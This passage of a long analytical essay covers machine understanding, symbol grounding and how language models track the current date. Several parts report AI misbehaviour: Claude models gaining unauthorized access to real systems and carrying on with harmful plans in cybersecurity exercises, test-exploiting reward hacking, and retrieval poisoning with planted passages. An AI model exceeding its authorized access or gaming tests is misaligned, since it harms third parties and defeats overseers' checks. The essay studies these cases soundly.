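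A November round with newer models had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. We would expect this from a system that retrieves a plausible plan and stops there. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because overworked people do the same and because a grader can see that an idea is old but not how the model arrived at it.

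In mathematics, by contrast, Lean rejects a familiar argument that doesn't fit the problem, so a system that starts with a retrieved method has to change it or try another. Without such a check, a system can keep its first familiar plan through to the final report. The difference between the two sets of results may therefore depend less on whether the models can produce new ideas than on whether anything forces them to move beyond familiar ones.

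The CIFAR speedrun, a contest with an exact score, gives some support to this reading. Competitors try to train a small image classifier to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. According to the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't add anything new to the best existing solution, so they started from the previous record-holder and mostly shortened its training schedule, whereas Claude Fable introduced changes of its own. All three models were timed the same way, so an exact score evidently isn't enough by itself, and the newer model was also better at using it. In early 2027, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal describes as a test of whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

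## How symbols connect to the world

Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using what its symbols stand for. So even a system that handles symbols extremely well may not be thinking about anything. Something must connect a clerk's words about the widow's payments to the widow and her money. According to several well-known arguments, nothing in a computer does this, and the connection exists only in the minds of the people who read its output.

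### Searle's room

Levesque's story about adding from a book was a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who published the Chinese room argument in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with paper, pencils, filing cabinets and a computer program written out in English. People outside push Chinese characters under the door. Searle follows the program by hand, comparing the characters' shapes, and pushes other characters back out. The program is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

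The first premise is that a computer running the program does only what Searle does, which is to handle symbols by their shapes. The second is that Searle can do this without understanding any Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, so the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. He doesn't deny that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he holds that the brain's biology does something no program can do alone.

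Block objected only to programs that search through recordings, but Searle's premises cover every program, including one that learns general rules and reasons with them. Evidence that a model has worked out the rules of a new game therefore doesn't count against his argument.

According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorize the program and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a person who runs a program in his head might be carrying out a process that understands things he doesn't. The systems reply doesn't prove that the room understands, but it exposes a gap in Searle's argument. A system can understand Chinese even if one of its parts doesn't, since no single brain cell understands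 Chinese either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the argument as setting the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to things. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, or "just more Chinese". He wouldn't know that some of the symbols came from a camera or that others moved an arm. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that adding a camera is enough. But it again relies on what the person in the room knows. If a certain symbol appears whenever a cup is in view and makes the arm reach for the cup, the symbol might be about the cup whether or not Searle knows it.

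### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into what he called the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry they look up leads to more characters they don't know.

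Harnad argues that a system needs something besides symbols, because a program connects its symbols only to other symbols, and connections among meaningless symbols can't give any of them a meaning. This conclusion is weaker than Searle's, because a machine could have more than symbols. Harnad proposed two kinds of sensory representation, one that preserves the shape of what the senses receive and one that picks out the features we use to sort things into categories. Only some words need to be connected directly to these representations. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

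Many researchers still accept the basic point. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes text as ungrounded and traces much of the meaning of "chair" to people's experience with chairs.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who message each other by underwater telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well. Then the islander reports that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

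Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained on text can't learn this relation, however much text it is given, because it receives only the words.

The thought experiment also includes a prediction that now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such practical questions, and they change the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. The octopus had overheard only two people, while a language model's training data include plenty of advice about bears, but defending the prediction on those grounds concedes that text can carry the practical knowledge the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller's argument from their definition still needs an answer, because it doesn't depend on the octopus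 failing.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its famous name by calling language models "stochastic parrots". People make sense of a text by assuming that somebody meant something by it. They argued that a language model means nothing by its output, so readers supply any meaning they find in it.

The description makes one claim about mechanism, that the system only stitches together observed sequences, and another about meaning, that its words aren't about anything. The circles that a small network uses for addition and the proofs of October and November 2026 are strong evidence against the first claim, but they don't refute the second. The argument for the second claim assumes that the model has no communicative intention, which is part of what people dispute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in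 a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Action without a stored plan

Searle, Harnad and Bender all start with symbols and ask what could give them meaning. Another group of critics, whose view became known as situated cognition, doubted that competent action depends mainly on manipulating symbols.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill rests on a practical familiarity with the world that nobody could write out as facts and rules. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system was designed for users following a plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she compares a plan to a canoeist's thoughts before running rapids. Thinking ahead helps the canoeist start from a good position, but once in the water the canoeist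 has to respond to the current. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots out of simple behaviours, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, that linked sensors to motors without a central map. He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date.

They argue that conditions change while a person acts, and that a person who can look at the surroundings doesn't need to store a description of them. So competent action doesn't have to follow a stored plan. This claim about how action works is compatible with either answer to Searle.

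Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, developed the idea into a working program. He thought that people continually decide afresh what to do and may use a plan as one resource, whereas AI researchers had mostly assumed that an agent makes a plan and then executes it. He also objected to explaining action by pattern matching, because a pattern can match only after somebody has described the situation in the pattern's terms. This is easy in a puzzle about stacked blocks, but in ordinary life a person has to choose among many ways of looking at things. The objection applies to many tests of language models. A Blocks World prompt, for example, lists each block and what it stands on, so a person or a program has already described the situation.

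### The cup I am reaching for

A conventional program gives every object a permanent name, such as CUP-37, and stores facts under that name. Agre proposed representing things by their present role in what the agent is doing, such as "the cup I am drinking from". He called this deictic representation, from a Greek word for pointing.

Suppose a cook is making tea in a kitchen with three identical green mugs and relies on these rules:

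| What the cook notices | What the cook does |
|---|---|
| The cup I am reaching for is upside down | Turns it over |
| The cup I am pouring into is nearly full | Stops pouring |
| The cup I am carrying is too hot | Puts it down |

As the cook reaches for the first mug, a flatmate takes it, so the cook reaches for the second. A program that gave each object a permanent name would have to record that CUP-37 is gone, choose CUP-38 and replace the name throughout its plan. The cook's rules refer to whichever cup the cook is reaching for, so they don't need to change, and they will work just as well in someone else's kitchen.

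Agre insists that a role picks out a particular cup because of what the cook's eyes and hands are doing. To represent the cup as empty, the agent must be able to keep track of whether it is empty, perhaps by glancing at it or lifting it. Deictic representation is therefore also an account of how some thoughts connect to things.

The method can cause mistakes when one object plays two roles. At an outdoor café, Agre put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down. Later he picked up the mug to drink, and the paper began to blow away. He had represented the mug as something to drink from and as a paperweight without connecting the two. Agre accepts that many activities also require other kinds of representation, including language.

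He and David Chapman tested the idea with Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. In its best move, the penguin kicks a cube so that it stops against another, in line with a bee, then goes behind the first cube and kicks it again. Pengi has no stored two-step plan for this. It makes the second kick because it detects a cube lined up with a bee, and if the bee has moved away by then, it does something else. Pengi won occasionally and played slightly better than Agre did.

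The part of Pengi that makes decisions has no memory, although its visual system can keep markers on a few objects. Each decision depends only on the signals arriving at that moment, so one could in principle write out the decision procedure as a lookup table. Its designers also foresaw the two-cube trick when they built the circuits. By the working definition, Pengi does very little reasoning, yet its signals about "the bee I am attacking" track a bee on the screen. The Chinese room could contain a program that reasons very well and still have no such link to anything outside the room.

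Situated cognition works best as an explanation of routine activity, because the surroundings offer less help with things that aren't present. A clerk working out what would happen to the widow's payments if she moved next year can't observe the move, so the clerk has to represent it somehow.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such thing can exist. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but people could recognize a stamp made of glass, or one that exists only online, without having considered either before, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its role among other concepts.

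Piantadosi and Hill also argue that people's concepts shape what they write, so text contains evidence of those roles, and a model that learns to predict text can recover some of them. They treat reference as one aspect of a concept, important for some concepts and not for others, and don't claim that models have the full human meaning of a word. On this view, the octopus lacks the part of "coconut" that concerns how coconuts look but may have much of the rest.

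This makes the question partly empirical, since researchers can check whether a model's internal states are related in the right way. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours and asked for the codes of others. The model did well at this. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" from a few examples in a grid made of text characters, and applied them in new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid world.

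When every direction in the rotated worlds turns by ninety degrees, north is still opposite south and east is still opposite west. The relations among the four words don't change, so they can't determine which way is north; the examples in the prompt did that. Conceptual roles can explain how a model uses "bear" sensibly in thousands of sentences, but it's less clear that they can explain why the word is about bears rather than something else with the same role.

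### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that a word's history connects it to the world. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends a text message with the same words. The trail is about nothing, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

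Luke has read one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech.

Mandelkern and Linzen draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam for the premise that reference depends on this kind of history and doesn't require experience of the thing. The words in a language model's training text have such histories, so if the model counts as part of the community that uses them, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

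Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model counts as a member of a speech community. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as other people do. Small children have this intention, although they couldn't explain it, and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. But we may accept him as a speaker so readily because he is a human being who can write "Get me out of here!" and mean it.

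The argument shows that a lack of sensory contact with Peano can't by itself stop a word from referring to him. But it shows little about thought, since Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and the sentences that Block's programmers recorded for their machine would also be about real people and places. Inherited reference also works better for "Peano" than for "the cup I am reaching for". That phrase picks out a different cup each time, as "now" picks out a different moment, and other people's past usage can't determine which cup it is.

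### What could ground a vector

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, could be about anything. They call this the vector grounding problem and argue that part of the confusion comes from using "grounding" for five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements represented inside the system |
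| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the people in a conversation agree that it means |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Some hold that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem. A stored image of a dog, for example, is another representation, and something has to make it an image of a dog. This counts against Harnad's solution. Harnad disagrees and argues that although words can pass on other people's experience, a system must connect some words to its own experience. Otherwise, like someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, it only gets from words to other words.

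Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state inside the system must carry information about the thing it refers to, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved that state because it carried the information. The second condition gives the state a function, which makes mistakes possible. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but indicating age isn't their function, so they can't misrepresent it. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

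Language models meet the first condition through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because what we have heard and read traces back to people who have. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to training on human preferences. If raters reward factual accuracy, training strengthens the states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model doesn't have to be right every time, since a state can have this function and sometimes fail to perform it.

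The weak point is that rewards depend on the raters' judgment rather than directly on the facts. If a rater hasn't heard that parliament replaced the pension rule in January, training will strengthen the old answer. The system's symbols are still connected to the world through the raters, much as a pupil's are through a teacher, but the connection is only as good as the raters' knowledge.

More tentatively, they argue that predicting text may be enough in some narrow domains. Researchers took a model trained only on Othello moves and altered its internal representation of the board so that a piece changed sides. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Training had apparently preserved a representation of the board because it helped predict moves. However, Vafa and colleagues' tests of an Othello model suggest that such training may preserve only part of the board.

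This account implies, oddly, that if an untrained network happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained model, its states would represent nothing, because no training had selected them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, even though the two networks would answer every question in the same way. On their view, no test of a model's answers, or even of its weights, could by itself establish that the model is grounded. Block, by contrast, treated his machine's history as irrelevant.

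*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that it isn't enough for understanding, since brain cells that represent edges don't understand edges. If their argument works, it solves Harnad's problem of how symbols connect to the world, but doesn't answer Searle's objection that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the grounding problem unsolved.

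### Having a camera and being corrected

Many current models accept images as well as text, and some control robots. But a camera gives a model only an input channel, which is not enough to settle whether its symbols connect to the world. If a model calls a pictured cup a bowl and the mistake has no consequences, the model has received information about the cup but no correction.

Suppose the model now controls a robot hand. If it misjudges the distance to the cup, the hand closes on air, and the next picture shows the cup still on the table. The model can use that picture to correct its estimate and try again, but the correction lasts only as long as the picture stays in the context. If developers also train the model on the outcomes of such attempts, failures change its weights and reduce the influence of whatever led it to misjudge the distance, so the cup's actual position helps determine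 which internal states survive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this distinction to existing systems. They consider CLIP a poor candidate for referential grounding, even though the model matches pictures with captions. This seems too harsh by their own standards. If predicting Othello moves can preserve a representation of the board, matching thousands of dog photographs with captions might preserve one of dogs. But they are right that pictures alone don't guarantee such a representation. Access to images doesn't guarantee accurate perception either, as the many visual errors in Humanity's First Exam show.

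Giving a language model a robot body doesn't guarantee that its symbols connect to the world. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple actions that other software carries out. The developers didn't train the language model on the robot's successes or failures, so working with a robot didn't change what the model's internal states represent. RT-2 and OpenVLA are different because their developers trained the models themselves to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

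In a blog post after the paper's publication in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière extend this to newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models on images, language, the robot's sense of its own position, and sequences of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training preserves at least some internal states because those states help the system choose actions that produce the right result.

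How far this is true depends on the training. Robot models learn a lot from recordings of successful movements, often made while a person steered the robot. Training then corrects the model when it departs from the recording, much as ordinary pre-training corrects a language model when it departs from a text. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people sense and do, and conclude that even this wouldn't ensure referential grounding, because the model only has data from other agents' contact with the world. The case is stronger for a robot that makes its own attempts and learns from whether they work.

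Language models without bodies can also learn in this way. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a mistaken expectation about what a function does can make a program fail, and training then weakens whatever produced the mistake. The correction comes from how the function behaves, without a human rater. If grounding is judged by this kind of correction, a model's representations of software may be better grounded than its representations of bears. But training corrects only the mistakes that the test detects, so a program that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test earns the same reward as one that works.

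Tools such as web search mostly correct a model while it is in use, for instance when a search returns a newer pension rule than the one in the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the representation then belongs to the model, to some component around it, or to the whole loop of model and tools.

In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour, and asks what makes a language model different. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller has a very simple representation of temperature, for example, since they don't think representation requires a mind. The more pressing problem is that their case for the newer robots rests on how developers train them, not on measurements. To test it, researchers could find the internal state that seems to represent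 the cup's position, alter it, and see whether the robot's hand reaches for the wrong place. They could then compare models trained on recordings with models trained on their own attempts.

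## Knowing what is the case now

A clerk's statement may refer to the right widow and the right money but be wrong because the rule has changed. The present is especially difficult because someone can have a complete and correct collection of facts and still be unable to tell from it which moment is now.

### The shopper and the sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to warn the shopper whose sack was leaking. The trail got thicker each time he went round the aisle. He finally realized that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped to fix the sack in his own cart.

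Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Only his later belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped. Replacing "I" with his name spoils the explanation, because a man who had forgotten his own name could believe that John Perry was making a mess and keep pushing his cart. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in this story essential because replacing it with any name or description would leave his stopping unexplained.

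The same thing happens with time. A professor who wants to be punctual believes all morning, correctly, that a meeting starts at noon. He sits still in his office until noon, then suddenly gets up. He already had that belief while he was sitting still, so it can't explain why he gets up when he does. He gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They would mark all the same sentences in it as true, but they disagree about where they are.

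Like the guidebook, a language model's weights may hold thousands of dated facts, such as a rule change on a certain date in January, but today's date can't be worked out from them. Adding the sentence "today is December 5" would help for only one day.

Perry solves this by separating what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. As the morning passes, the professor goes from thinking "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" and, if he is late, to "the meeting has begun". He believes the same thing about noon throughout, but the first state leads him to prepare, the second to leave and the third to apologize. People who don't notice that time has passed don't adjust their states. Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in Washington Irving's story, wakes in the states he fell asleep in and believes he is a young man.

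Some philosophers think Perry found nothing special. *The Inessential Indexical* (Cappelen and Dever, 2013) sets out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion", a phrase quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which defends Perry. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan (1990) argues that the relations to the world that people must take into account when they act are not, in general, the ones indexicals express. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry replies that many critics misread him, because he never claimed that a thinker needs an inner word for "now". Someone who sees a full mug of beer on the table learns what is there at that time and place, and can reach for it, without such a word.

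This reply explains why the problem is worse for a language model than for an animal. Perception comes from the perceiver's current surroundings, so it doesn't need a date. Agre's cook relies on this when acting on whichever cup is in hand. But a news report from 2019 and one from this morning reach the model in the same form. A system that receives only text must find a date in it or infer one.

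### The year in a verb

A model learns from text written at many different times, so "this year" can mean 2019 in one document and 2024 in another. Developers release a model months after its training cutoff, and people use it for months or years after that. If the harness puts today's date in the context, that date will therefore almost always be later than anything in the training data.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two tests to find out which year a model treats as the current one. The first uses grammar. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and assigns probabilities to the next word. "Was" and "were" place 1960 in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" place it in the present or future. The model's current year is the first year y for which

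p(was or were | y) < p(is, are or will | y)

In 13 base models, the average distance between this year and the end of the pre-training data was about 10 months. An older method, based on how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.7 years. Adding a month to the sentence reduced the average error to 9 months. Most of the remaining error came from one model that placed the present in January 2029, and the other twelve were off by less than five months on average.

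The tense appears to come from the statistics of the training text. The training data for one of these models, OLMo2, is public, and the researchers counted which tense followed "In [year] there" in samples from its two stages of pre-training. The counts implied a current year of 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The current year implied by the trained models' own choice of tense also moved later, from 2021 or 2022 after the first stage to 2023 or 2024 after the second.

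The second test asks for the current year directly, using ten differently worded prompts. Base models do badly. The smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After further training on examples of instructions and replies, it gave 2023 every time, the most common year in those examples.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change which year versions of this small model treated as current. They stated a different year in the prompt, trained the model on examples in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount, or edited its weights directly. The table gives the results for five of their eight target years, listing the year the model stated and then the year its verbs implied.

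| Target year | Year stated in the prompt | Training on shifted years | Weight edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2022 / 2223 |

Training on shifted years moved the stated year to within one year of every target, but the verbs matched the target in only one of the eight models. When a model trained to expect a year in the prompt was given one, its stated year was correct for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs matched for only 1.7%. Weight edits aimed at tense brought the verbs to within six years of every target but left the stated year unchanged.

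The two answers also seem to depend on different parts of the network. The researchers could change the verb by replacing the value along one direction in the model's activity at the year token with the value for another year. For the direct question, they found no location that mattered consistently across wordings. A model that gives the correct year but still writes about last year in the future tense is a little like Perry's professor, who could have said at any time that the meeting was at noon.

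Most of the target years, such as 1988, are ones that no model would need to be given in practice. The 1.7% success rate is six years out of 351, and the verb-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the matches must have been close to the model's own year. When the target was 2029, the prompt did move the verb-based year to match it. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence about a model that is only a year or two out of date, which is the usual case. Results also vary widely among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated every target year correctly, but their verbs matched 53% and 1% of the target years, respectively.

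### Choosing between stored facts

A date in the prompt can help a model choose among facts it has stored. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct endings, but putting "In 2010" in front makes the answer Real Madrid, and "In 2020" makes it Juventus. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) traces the effect of the year inside four models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights.

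The researchers blocked attention to the year from one part of the sentence at a time. Blocking it from the name in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, as did blocking it from the final word, "for", from the middle layers onward. The year therefore affects the answer in two ways. First, it changes the representation of "Ronaldo" into something closer to "Ronaldo in 2010". When the researchers transplanted such a representation into a prompt with a different year, the score of the original year's answer rose and that of the new year's answer fell, while the scores of answers for other years hardly changed. Second, the final position attends to the year directly, and feed-forward layers near the top of the network turn that information into a preference for one answer.

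The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and both contribute in most sentences. The route through the name contributes 64% to 75% of the combined effect for facts about political offices and other positions, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

This is still retrieval, but the model also matches on the date. Niwa and colleagues studied only facts that the models already recalled correctly, in English sentences that begin with the year. The date cannot help a model retrieve a club that Ronaldo joined after the cutoff, because the model has no stored record of it.

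A model may favor an outdated fact over a newer one it also holds when the question doesn't include a date. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a post such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. They kept the cases in which a base model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. Without the date, the model favored the older name in 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%.

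A short date at the start of the prompt brought back the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. The rates are this high partly because Hossain and colleagues had selected conflicts in which a dated question already favored the newer name. Still, the result shows that a model can give an outdated answer even when it has stored the newer fact. The older name may have an advantage because it appeared in more of the training text, though the researchers could test this only indirectly.

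### When the context contradicts the weights

If the newer fact is missing from the weights, it has to come from the context, and the model then has to choose between it and the older answer in its weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single source in the context at least 94% of the time when nothing in the prompt called up their own competing knowledge.

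Relying on retrieved text isn't always an advantage. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when a model's memory conflicts with search results, the memory is right 47.4% of the time. A model that always deferred to the search results would lose those correct answers. Attackers can also plant false text for a model to find. In one attack the paper cites, planting five passages per question succeeded about 90% of the time.

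*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that altered passages changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. Such a model would more readily change its answer about a country's capital than about the name of last season's coach. It would be more sensible for a model to rely on the passage most readily for facts that change.

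### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model what day it was. According to BusinessGhana, the model's pre-training data went only through 2024, and it insisted that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, pictures and search results, Gemini replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly proved they were fake.

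Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once Gemini could search, it accepted the date, apologized and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong". It also expressed amazement at Nvidia's market value, though this doesn't show that it felt amazed.

In February 2026, a user reported that Gemini 3, even with search, still treated real news as fiction in its written reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, it found and gave the right name, but its reasoning described the 2026 articles as satire or an alternate reality. In another conversation, the prompt stated the date, and Gemini took this as further evidence that somebody was testing it with an invented scenario. It still used the current information, and its answers were usually reasonable.

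Gemini's suspicion made sense given its evidence. It had no way to check the articles, people try to fool chatbots, and image generators can produce a convincing front page. Developers also test models in made-up situations, so a strange prompt may well be a test.

Gemini seems to have weighed this evidence incorrectly. It had no record of events from 2025, but a model trained on data through 2024 would have none whether the year was 2024 or 2025, so this favors neither year. The news looked unfamiliar, but so does any real news from a year outside the training data. The public can use a model only after its release, which comes months after its training cutoff, so even before receiving Karpathy's message, Gemini should have treated 2025 or 2026 as far more likely than 2024. The screenshots were weak evidence, but they also supported a later date.

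### Told that it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Unlike Gemini, which rejected a true statement about its situation, these models started from a false one and then had hours of evidence against it.

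Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, and took signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question.

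The gap between 79% and 1% is partly due to the method. The copies were answering a direct question, and they hadn't seen the instructions about a simulation, which were a legitimate reason to expect one. In a more telling test, Anthropic stopped the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure later fell almost to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the systems were real. Late in the run, it jumped back to about 40%, right after a compaction condensed the earlier context. This suggests that the model's own earlier text helped sustain its wrong belief.

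Recognizing that the target might be real wouldn't have been enough to stop the models. In reruns of one decision point, adding signs of a real system increased how often Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet reliably stopped it from carrying out its original plan. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this side of the behavior recklessness, which is a separate fault from misjudging the situation.

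An internal research model investigated whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped at once, though in most reruns it carried on. In July, Anthropic said the models apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about their beliefs on the basis of what they wrote.

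In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't show what they would do in a real system that looks like a simulation.

### The traveler and the two dates

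Suppose a woman comes home after six months at a polar station without news. Her information is old too, and she will be wrong about the price of coffee and perhaps about who is prime minister. But she knows when she left and how long she has been away, so if a newspaper names a prime minister she has never heard of, she doesn't assume the newspaper is fake. She also checks the exchange rate before changing money, without being prompted.

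Rip Van Winkle's information is out of date in the same way as the traveler's, but he thinks it is current. Block's Robinson Crusoe is like the traveler, because he knows he has been on an island. Gemini 3 behaved more like Rip Van Winkle until it could search.

To be in the traveler's position, a model needs to know today's date and the age of its information. Developers can easily put the date in the prompt, but the age of the information is less certain than it seems. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers publish with their models' answers. Anthropic gives January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the model's answer was April 2024. For Claude 3 Opus, the company gives August 2023 and the model's answer was 2021. People keep writing about a month's events for years, so the last months before a cutoff are probably underrepresented in the training data, and a model's knowledge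 fades out instead of ending on one day. A prompt can also state the official cutoff, but the traveler does more than subtract one date from the other.

### Searching without being asked

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models check for changes that nobody has mentioned. For example, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5, 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists, outspoken about early flaws in programming languages, could write a new foreword for a book, and a model fails if it recommends Hoare.

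The researchers built many such pairs from deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each model, they kept only the indirect requests for which it recommended the person in all three attempts without a search tool. So if the model leaves the person out once it can search, the search is the likely reason. This selection also makes the test harder than ordinary use, because a model that doesn't check will nearly always fail.

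Eight models took the test with search available. When asked directly at high reasoning effort, nearly all found at least 96.5% of the deaths. With the developers' own search tools, accuracy was lower on the indirect requests than on the direct ones, by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. For departures from office, the drops were 15.0 and 18.7 points. Models probably check officeholders more often because offices change hands routinely.

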